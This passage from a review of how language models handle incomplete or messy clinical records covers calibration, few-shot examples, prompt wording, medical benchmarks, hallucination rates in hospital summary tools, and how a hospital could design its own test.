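| Dropped | 0.54 / 0.48 / 0.43 | 0.32 / 0.41 / 0.35 | 0.26 / 0.34 / 0.28 | 0.30 / 0.30 / 0.26 |
| Labelled | 0.54 / 0.42 / 0.32 | 0.33 / 0.41 / 0.32 | 0.26 / 0.33 / 0.27 | 0.29 / 0.30 / 0.27 |
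| Open instruction | 0.47 / 0.26 / 0.16 | 0.32 / 0.36 / 0.28 | 0.28 / 0.37 / 0.29 | 0.34 / 0.31 / 0.28 |
| Explicit instruction | 0.45 / 0.25 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.32 / 0.26 | 0.18 / 0.29 / 0.24 | 0.23 / 0.23 / 0.21 |

Without examples, the label changed ECE by about 0.01 at most. In AbsenceBench, markers at the gaps helped models find missing lines, but a model that detects a missing lactate result must still infer what the gap implies. When the open instruction asked for this inference, the larger models tended to raise their risk estimates, although doctors usually order fewer tests for stable patients.

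The explicit instruction gave the lowest ECE in all 12 comparisons. But it also gave away the answer, and it may have worked partly by lowering every prediction. When most patients survive, an ECE near 0.5 probably means that the model greatly overestimates their risk. Such a model would improve if it predicted fewer deaths, even if it ignored which tests were missing. There is some evidence that the models did more than this. The patients whose predictions improved under the explicit instruction tended to be those for whom a simple logistic regression also improved when its inputs included which values were missing. But this overlap could also occur if both changes lowered the predicted risk mainly for survivors. A prompt that gave only the unit's usual death rate would be a useful control.

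In the 2025 version, a logistic regression on 5,000 MIMIC-IV patients associated a missing bicarbonate result with a lower risk of death and a missing oxygen saturation reading with a higher one. The individual weights are hard to interpret, because a missing red cell count and a missing haematocrit had opposite effects even though both normally come from the same blood count.

Examples helped the smallest model with every prompt. It was much better calibrated with 20 examples and the explicit instruction than with 50 examples and no instruction. This fits the paper's theoretical argument that a correct instruction narrows the patterns a model must consider, so the model needs fewer examples to find the right one. A wrong instruction could rule out the right pattern.

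Only the smallest model improved consistently across all prompts as examples were added, although the paper describes a consistent improvement. Twenty examples made the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models worse with every prompt. The 14-billion-parameter model was still worse with 50 examples than with none, though the difference was within the margin of error for three of the four prompts.

The examples also made larger models overconfident about some patients who later died. If a model lowers such a patient's predicted risk of death from 20% to 2%, the log loss for that patient rises from 1.6 to 3.9. In one published response, the model compared a patient with numbered examples and rated the risk as moderate rather than severe because the worst signs were absent. Such comparisons are unreliable when only a few of the example patients died, because a patient in danger may happen to look more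 like the survivors.

Kobayashi and colleagues repeated the test without examples on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma. The open instruction raised Gemma's log loss from 0.640 to 0.788, which is worse than predicting a 50% risk for every patient. The explicit instruction lowered it to 0.516. MedGemma reached only 0.595 with that instruction, so medical training didn't help here.

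Logistic regression trained on the whole dataset scored 0.518 with the pattern of gaps and 0.579 without it, which confirms that the gaps carried information. However, the regression is a weak baseline for the language models. Its ECE of 0.276 is strangely high for a model fitted to the same kind of patients, perhaps because the fitting gave extra weight to deaths.

The 2025 version tested ten models, including GPT-5, on predicting long stays, deaths and readmissions. It proposed that larger models benefit more from labels and instructions. However, none of its estimates of the effect of model size was statistically significant, and the later results with the open instruction suggest that larger models benefit less.

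These experiments concern forecasts, where a gap can be useful evidence on average, but a decision about one patient may depend on the missing value itself. If nobody measured a patient's potassium, the doctor probably wasn't worried about it, but that doesn't make it safe to add spironolactone. Telling a model to treat gaps as reassuring would be dangerous in such a case. Telling it to look for evidence is safer but may do little, as in EHR-RobustGym.

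### Solved examples for reading notes

Few-shot prompting has been studied for longer as a way to extract facts from notes. In this task the answer is usually in the text, and the model has to learn what counts as an answer and how to write it. Agrawal and colleagues (2022), cited by Kobayashi and colleagues, found that GPT-3 could extract information from clinical notes after seeing a few solved examples or none.

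*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison of 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using hospital notes, case reports and online consultations. Adding five randomly chosen examples to the prompt raised the average scores of 91 models. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5 out of 100 and DeepSeek-R1 from 44.2 to 51.4. Scores rose a great deal on extraction tasks but stayed near 15 for assigning medical codes. Telling models to reason step by step helped only 11 of them, and only slightly, much as in Koo's test.

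Some of the gain probably came from learning the answer format. The score of Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B, a small medical model, rose from 14.2 to 33.1 with examples, and Wu and colleagues report that several small and medical models often failed to give a valid response. *Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Large Language Models for Medical VQA* (2025) tested advice about wounds and found that a few examples mostly fixed the format but left the replies generic. Examples would help less if software already forced the model to use the right format.

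Models can also copy answers from the examples. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026), some models gave the diagnosis from an example instead of the one in the new note. Examples didn't improve the accuracy of diagnostic codes, and some models given examples miscoded a streptococcal throat infection that they had coded correctly without them.

Higher scores on messy notes also don't show that examples make a model more tolerant of messy notes. Showing that would require testing clean and damaged notes, each with and without examples. BRIDGE has no clean versions of its notes. Joshi and colleagues tested both clean and damaged text, but always with five examples, so their study can't show whether the examples helped.

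### Choosing similar examples

Mouheb, Pomp and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports*, compared ways of choosing examples. They had Llama-3.1-70B extract findings from 947 Dutch reports from a memory clinic, using half of the reports as a pool of examples and testing on the rest. Each prompt contained three examples, chosen at random, by hand, by shared words or by similar meaning. For shared words, the researchers used Jaccard similarity:

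Similarity = words found in both reports / words found in either report

"No microbleeds seen" and "No infarcts seen" have two words in common out of four different words, so their similarity is 0.5. Microbleeds are tiny bleeds in the brain, and infarcts are areas of tissue that died from lack of blood. The table shows how often the model extracted the right count, in per cent:

| Count | No examples | Random | Chosen by hand | Shared words | Similar meaning |
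|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microbleeds | 80 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 92 |
| All infarcts | 66 | 73 | 76 | 81 | 78 |
| Infarcts in the cerebellum | 61 | 65 | 69 | 78 | 73 |

For microbleeds, any examples worked, while similar ones did better on the harder counts. Across all the findings, examples with shared words did significantly better than random ones, but not significantly better than the other two methods.

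Most of the remaining errors involved gaps, and the model often confused a finding that was absent with one the report didn't mention. A report that says there are no infarcts supports a count of zero, but if it doesn't mention infarcts, the count is missing. When Mouheb and colleagues treated "missing" and "absent" as the same answer, accuracy on some findings rose by up to 14 points. Examples probably helped by showing how the annotators had treated reports that didn't mention a finding. Format explains little of the improvement. Without examples, the model wrongly returned an empty answer for about 13 of the 474 reports in each test, compared with two when the examples had shared words. The difference of 11 reports accounts for about 2 points of the 15-point gain on infarcts.

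All the reports came from one clinic, where the most similar report may have the same author or follow the same template. Another hospital would need its own annotated examples. Retrieved examples also worked better than fixed ones in *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions*, where models wrote the conclusions of 599 reports on scans of the lung arteries. Some patients in that dataset had several scans, so a retrieved example could have been another report on the same patient unless the researchers prevented this. *Extracting epilepsy‐related information from unstructured clinic letters using large language models* used whole letters as examples and warns that including too many can exhaust a computer's memory.

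Examples of similar patients were much less useful for predicting outcomes. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) covers 11 groups of cancer patients in MIMIC-IV and predicts death within 90 days of leaving hospital. Similar patients worked no better than random ones as examples, and both made the model worse at ranking patients by risk than using the patient's own note alone. Accuracy rose only because the model predicted fewer deaths.

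This difference makes sense because a similar report shows the model how to record a finding, and it can apply the same method directly to the next report, but a similar patient's outcome is partly chance. Among patients with a 20% risk of death, four out of five survive, so one survivor among the examples is weak evidence about another patient's outcome.

Examples can still help a model that does very badly without them. In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026), a model predicting a clinical outcome from a table of patient data was 49% accurate without examples and identified none of the patients who had the outcome. With examples, accuracy rose to 68%. XGBoost, a standard method trained on the same kind of table, reached 82%. The examples may mainly have shown the model that the outcome was common.

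### One case in 21 wordings

If a prompt's wording can improve an answer, incidental changes in wording may also alter it. *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* (Harada, 2026) tested this on six invented emergencies, such as pneumonia progressing to sepsis. Each case unfolded in three stages within one conversation. Three models gave probabilities for ten diagnoses and eight actions, such as giving antibiotics or moving the patient to intensive care.

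Harada wrote a neutral prompt and 20 variants that changed features such as politeness, punctuation, urgency or the intended audience, while the clinical facts stayed the same. The measure of change was the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence used in MEDSYN, between a model's probabilities with the neutral prompt and with each variant. These are the results with the basic system instructions:

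| Model | Distance, diagnoses | Distance, actions | Top action changed, last stage | Unusable output, last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.253 | 0.359 | 47% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.151 | 0.196 | 39% | 0% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.157 | 0.328 | 58% | 27% |

Actions changed more than diagnoses for every model. A change isn't necessarily an error, because several actions may be reasonable, and a small shift in probability can reverse a choice between two that a model rates about equally. No clinician judged the answers. Some variants could also justify a different action, since a prompt that stresses urgency or avoiding severe illness changes what the user seems to want. A polite phrase was the most disruptive variant for gpt-oss under one set of instructions, although it shouldn't change what the user seems to want.

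The figures probably overstate the effect of wording. The models' settings allowed some randomness, and the paper doesn't report how much a model's answers varied when the neutral prompt was repeated. Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted that variation in their study of patients' messages and still found that wording changed the advice. In Harada's test, each model was given its own earlier answers, so a random difference at the first stage could carry through to the last. Distances were larger at the last stage than at the first in all nine combinations of model and system instructions.

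System instructions designed to make answers more stable reduced the average distance by 27% for Gemma but by less than 4% for the other two models. They also raised gpt-oss's share of unusable outputs at the last stage from 27% to 40%. Gemma always produced usable output, but at the last stage its named first choice was the action it gave the highest probability only about 40% of the time. A program that read the named action could therefore recommend something different from one that read the probabilities in the same response.

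## Whether test results carry over to real hospital records

Harada invented all six emergencies, and most researchers who compared clean and degraded records added the defects themselves. Such experiments can show that a defect causes errors, but not how many errors a hospital should expect, because that also depends on how common the defect is there and what the hospital uses the model for. Studies of tools in use have found several of the same kinds of error, but in those studies it is much harder to tell which errors came from defects in the record.

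### From an artificial defect to a hospital

Suppose swapping letters in discharge summaries lowers a model's accuracy by four points. A hospital that expects its own typing errors to lower accuracy by the same amount is making five assumptions, any of which could be wrong.

Test results carry over to real records only if the added defects resemble real ones. Experimenters imitate dictation errors with sound-alike words, which are rare in real dictation. Artificial defects can also be too mild, as simulated page damage was in the test of 58 document-reading models.

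The defect also has to be as common in the experiment as in the hospital, or somebody has to correct for the difference:

Extra errors per 100 records = records per 100 with the defect × added chance of an error in each

Suppose 80 of every 100 records contain a misspelling that raises the chance of a wrong answer by half a percentage point, and 5 lack an allergy list, which raises that chance by 40 points. Per 100 records, the misspellings would cause an average of 0.4 extra wrong answers and the missing lists would cause 2. Joshi and colleagues used such extreme error rates that their results would need a large correction before being applied to real hospital records. That correction would assume that harm shrinks in proportion to the error rate and that defects don't make each other worse.

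The test has to use a task that the hospital needs. Koo's steady scores on broad diagnostic categories are weak evidence of how well a model reads a drug dose. Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026), in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, worked with seven cancer research teams to extract facts the teams wanted from patients' notes. Only two of the 14 extraction tasks succeeded without substantial revision. The clinicians knew which notes to trust for a particular fact but had trouble putting that judgement into a prompt.

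Tests need to measure the harm that individual errors could cause, because error rates and average harm scores can miss the few most dangerous ones. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), reviewers found that only 33% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 visits were free of errors. The errors averaged 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm, but three scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm is possible.

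How much staff edit a draft is an even less reliable guide. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a trial on 100 hospital admissions in which residents edited a smaller share of AI-written summaries than of physician-written ones. Senior physicians then found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts.

Finally, an experiment that measures the effect of added defects needs clean records to start from. Many experiments use MIMIC notes, which Kwon and colleagues found already contain many defects. Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients when their records are accurate, 80% with the records as they stand, and 78% after an experimenter adds noise. The experiment would show a loss of two points, although defects have lowered the model's accuracy by 12. Research copies can also contain defects that the hospital's own records lack. Sivaraman's team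 preferred notes with patients' identities intact, because the software that removes names often removed useful dates too.

### Why the best models score 92 on exams and 44.8 on BRIDGE

BRIDGE, the collection of 87 tasks described earlier, uses existing clinical text, so its defects are real rather than simulated. Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care* reports that the top model scored as high as 92 on medical exams but only 44.8% on BRIDGE. According to Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026), this means that even the best model handled fewer than half of the tasks.

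The paper by Wu and colleagues supports neither account. The two numbers belong to different models: DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on licensing-exam questions and 44.2 on BRIDGE, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44.8 on BRIDGE. Nor is 44.8 the best result, since Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 55.5 with five solved examples in the prompt. The overall score also isn't a share of tasks completed. It averages several measures, on which even good answers get very different scores. These are the best results without examples, each from whichever model did best:

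| Task | Main measure | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one text follows from another | Accuracy | 87.6 |
| Classifying a text | Accuracy | 70.9 |
| Finding medical terms and their types | F1 | 49.4 |
| Rating the similarity of two texts | Accuracy | 48.5 |
| Summarising | Word overlap | 34.7 |
| Extracting events with their details | F1 | 31.8 |
| Answering questions | Word overlap | 18.4 |
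| Assigning standard codes | Accuracy or F1 | 9.9 |

A summary that scores 35 for word overlap can still be accurate, because it loses points wherever its wording differs from the reference. When the model only had to choose among a few fixed answers about a pair of texts, the best score was close to the exam result.

Several other findings show that messy text can't account for the whole gap. Most models scored higher when given solved examples, even though the records were unchanged. Every model also did better on one set of English sentence pairs than on its Russian translation, although the medical content was the same. Wu and colleagues didn't recheck the answer keys from the original datasets, so some correct answers may have been marked wrong. Some of the text also comes from published case reports, which are probably tidier than hospital notes. To measure the effect of messy text,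 researchers would have to run the same tasks on corrected versions of the same notes.

### What the benchmarks cover

Exams leave out most of what hospital staff do with records. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, bases its test, MedHELM, on a list of 121 medical tasks in 22 groups, which 29 clinicians reviewed. MedHELM has 37 benchmarks, at least one for each group. But 15 groups have only one, so a model that scores well on it may still do poorly on the group's other tasks.

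The nine models tested in MedHELM, all from 2024 and early 2025, scored between 0.74 and 0.85 out of 1 for writing clinical notes and between 0.53 and 0.63 for administrative work, such as assigning billing codes. As with BRIDGE, the measures differ between tasks, so the lower scores don't prove that administrative work is harder. MedHELM doesn't systematically test whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and its developers left the study of handing uncertain cases to a human for future work. It therefore provides little evidence on how models respond when a record lacks the answer.

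BRIDGE includes hospital notes, so the paper is mistaken in criticising it for not using real patient records. MedHELM includes several sets of exam-style questions.

MedHELM uses a jury of three language models to grade free-text answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 between the clinicians themselves. So the jury agrees with clinicians about as well as another clinician would, at least on the 56 answers compared, which came from two of the 13 free-text benchmarks. This doesn't show that the jury catches rare, dangerous errors, and the ordinary judges that Fox and colleagues tested rarely detected omissions.

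### One hospital's habits

Much of the evidence about messy records comes from MIMIC, a dataset from a single Boston hospital, and MedHELM's private patient data come from Stanford. Other hospitals can have different shorthand, templates and even normal values.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on primary care in Africa, where evaluators found invented or clinically inaccurate content in 50 of the tool's 1,469 responses (3.4%). In 14 of the 50, the tool misidentified a drug or expanded an acronym wrongly. For instance, it read "FGC" (fair general condition) as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although the clinic was in Nairobi, about 1,800 metres above sea level, where the air contains less oxygen.

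Another response stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration, when the note didn't mention hydration at all. Llama made the same kind of mistake with the Dutch brain scan reports. The defects occurred naturally in these clinics' notes, so the study is good evidence that ambiguous shorthand and missing findings cause errors outside the laboratory. It doesn't give an error rate for each defect, because that would require knowing how many notes contained that defect.

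### Questions that models have already seen

Public test questions can enter a model's training data, which raises scores and can hide the effect of defects in a record. A model that has memorised the answer to a case may still give it after an experimenter removes the supporting evidence, so the removal appears harmless.

Wu and colleagues checked for leaked test items by giving models the first 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 tokens of each item and asking for the next five. They counted an item as possibly leaked if a model reproduced the exact text at three or more of these points, and most of the tasks showed no sign of leakage. However, the check detects only word-for-word recall, and a model may have learned an answer without memorizing the question's wording. Fourteen of MedHELM's datasets are private, which is a stronger safeguard.

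### Errors in daily use

The largest recent count of hallucinations comes from an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues, which Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises. They studied a summary tool built into the Epic record system at a seven-hospital group. An automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 facts and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations, about seven per summary.

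Yesil Science treats every flagged fact as fabricated, so its fabrication rate depends on the detector's accuracy. Physicians checked the detector on only five summaries and disagreed with it on about nine of 295 facts, or 3%. If it were wrong equally often on the other summaries, the true fabrication rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 15%, depending on whether the errors were false alarms or misses. Five summaries are also too few to be sure of the detector's error rate.

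On average, the tool used only 5.8% of a patient's available notes. This matters less if most of the other notes repeated old text, but a search that selective can easily miss something important. When staff regenerated a summary, the second version had the same meaning as the first only 37.9% of the time. In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, while 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little checking.

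Stanford's ChatEHR lets staff ask questions about a patient's record. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) estimate that its summaries contain an average of 0.73 statements with no support in the record and 1.60 that contradict it. That is about a third of the number in the Epic summaries, but the tools, summaries and counting methods all differed. Neither count includes omissions.

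Physicians using an earlier Epic tool noticed omissions far more often than false information. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected written comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries in 2024. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinated or wrong information five times. One of the five was a serious error, in which the summary changed a note's description of a patient's narrowed heart valve from "severe" to "moderate". The physicians probably overlooked other omissions.

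Kahl and colleagues also found direct evidence that long records caused problems. The tool ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens, including its own output. The physicians complained about such limits 27 times, and in one case the tool had room for only two notes. Current models can process far more text, so this problem should now be rarer.

Stanford (2026) reports more favourable results from a small pilot of another of its own tools at one hospital unit, where the discharge summaries were safe and errors were rare. Physicians reported much less burnout but saved only a modest amount of time. Records that arrive as documents may be harder to summarise. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, GPT-4o summarised charts available only as PDF files, and clinicians had to correct errors in 40%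 of cases.

These totals combine errors caused by the record with errors the model would have made even with a perfect record. Comparing well-documented patients with poorly documented ones would help separate them, but the two groups probably differ in other ways. Poorly documented patients may also have more diseases and more doctors, which would make their cases harder even if every note were accurate.

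A model's error rate also needs to be compared with a human error rate. Most of the residents' notes that Grattan and colleagues checked contained errors, so a model can make many mistakes and still match current practice. The trial at NYU Langone compared a model with physicians on the same kind of document, and the physicians made fewer errors.

### Designing a local test

Experimenters usually start with a clean record and damage it. A hospital can instead take a random sample of its own recent records and have clinicians repair them, checking doses against the medication log, results against the laboratory's system and doubtful statements with whoever wrote them. The model then does the same task with the original record and the repaired one. The defects are real, they occur at their natural rate, and the records have never been published, so the model is unlikely to have seen them.

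The people repairing the records should correct only the defects, because if they also tidy the prose, the test can't separate the effect of the defects from the effect of the writing style. Some facts can't be restored because nobody recorded them. In those cases, the right response to the original record may be to ask for the missing information or abstain, and the answer key has to reflect that. Defects that the repairers overlook stay in both versions, so the test will probably understate the total harm. If poorly documented patients are rare, the hospital can sample more of them and report their results separately.

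The number of pairs required depends on how many answers switch between right and wrong:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × *s* / *d*²

*s* is the share of cases that switch between right and wrong, and *d* is the net drop in accuracy. The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. If repairing the record would turn 10% of answers from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, *s* is 0.15, *d* is 0.05, and the hospital needs about 470 pairs. If it instead compared separate groups of patients, with accuracies of 80% and 75%, it would need about 1,090 patients in each group.

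Even a test on 470 cases can miss rare but serious errors. If a test finds none in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 470 cases, that is roughly six patients per 1,000.

Reviewers should grade each error by its likely harm, using weights that the hospital fixes before it sees any results. In this invented example, a serious error counts as much as 20 minor ones:

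| | Minor errors | Serious errors | Total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Model B | 15 | 3 | 18 | 75 |

Model B makes fewer errors but scores worse when errors are weighted by harm. If serious errors had a weight of 5 instead of 20, its weighted total would be 30 and it would score better, so the hospital should also report the number of serious errors separately. Errors in drugs, doses, frequencies and laboratory results are often dangerous. For tools that search records, the *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from CHAI, an industry coalition, recommends measuring how well the software extracts these fields from raw text.

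Clinicians should do the same task as the model, using the unrepaired records and a realistic amount of time. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) shows how to compare the results fairly. Its 22 physician reviewers assessed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or a model had written them, and more than one reviewer assessed each summary. The model should also do each task several times, because the Epic summaries changed so much from one attempt to the next.

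The results apply only to the model and records tested. For each automated task, Shah and colleagues keep a set of patients with answers that clinicians have checked, and they rerun the task on this set whenever the underlying model changes. They also periodically extract some of those patients' records again to catch failures in data retrieval or changes in how staff write their notes.
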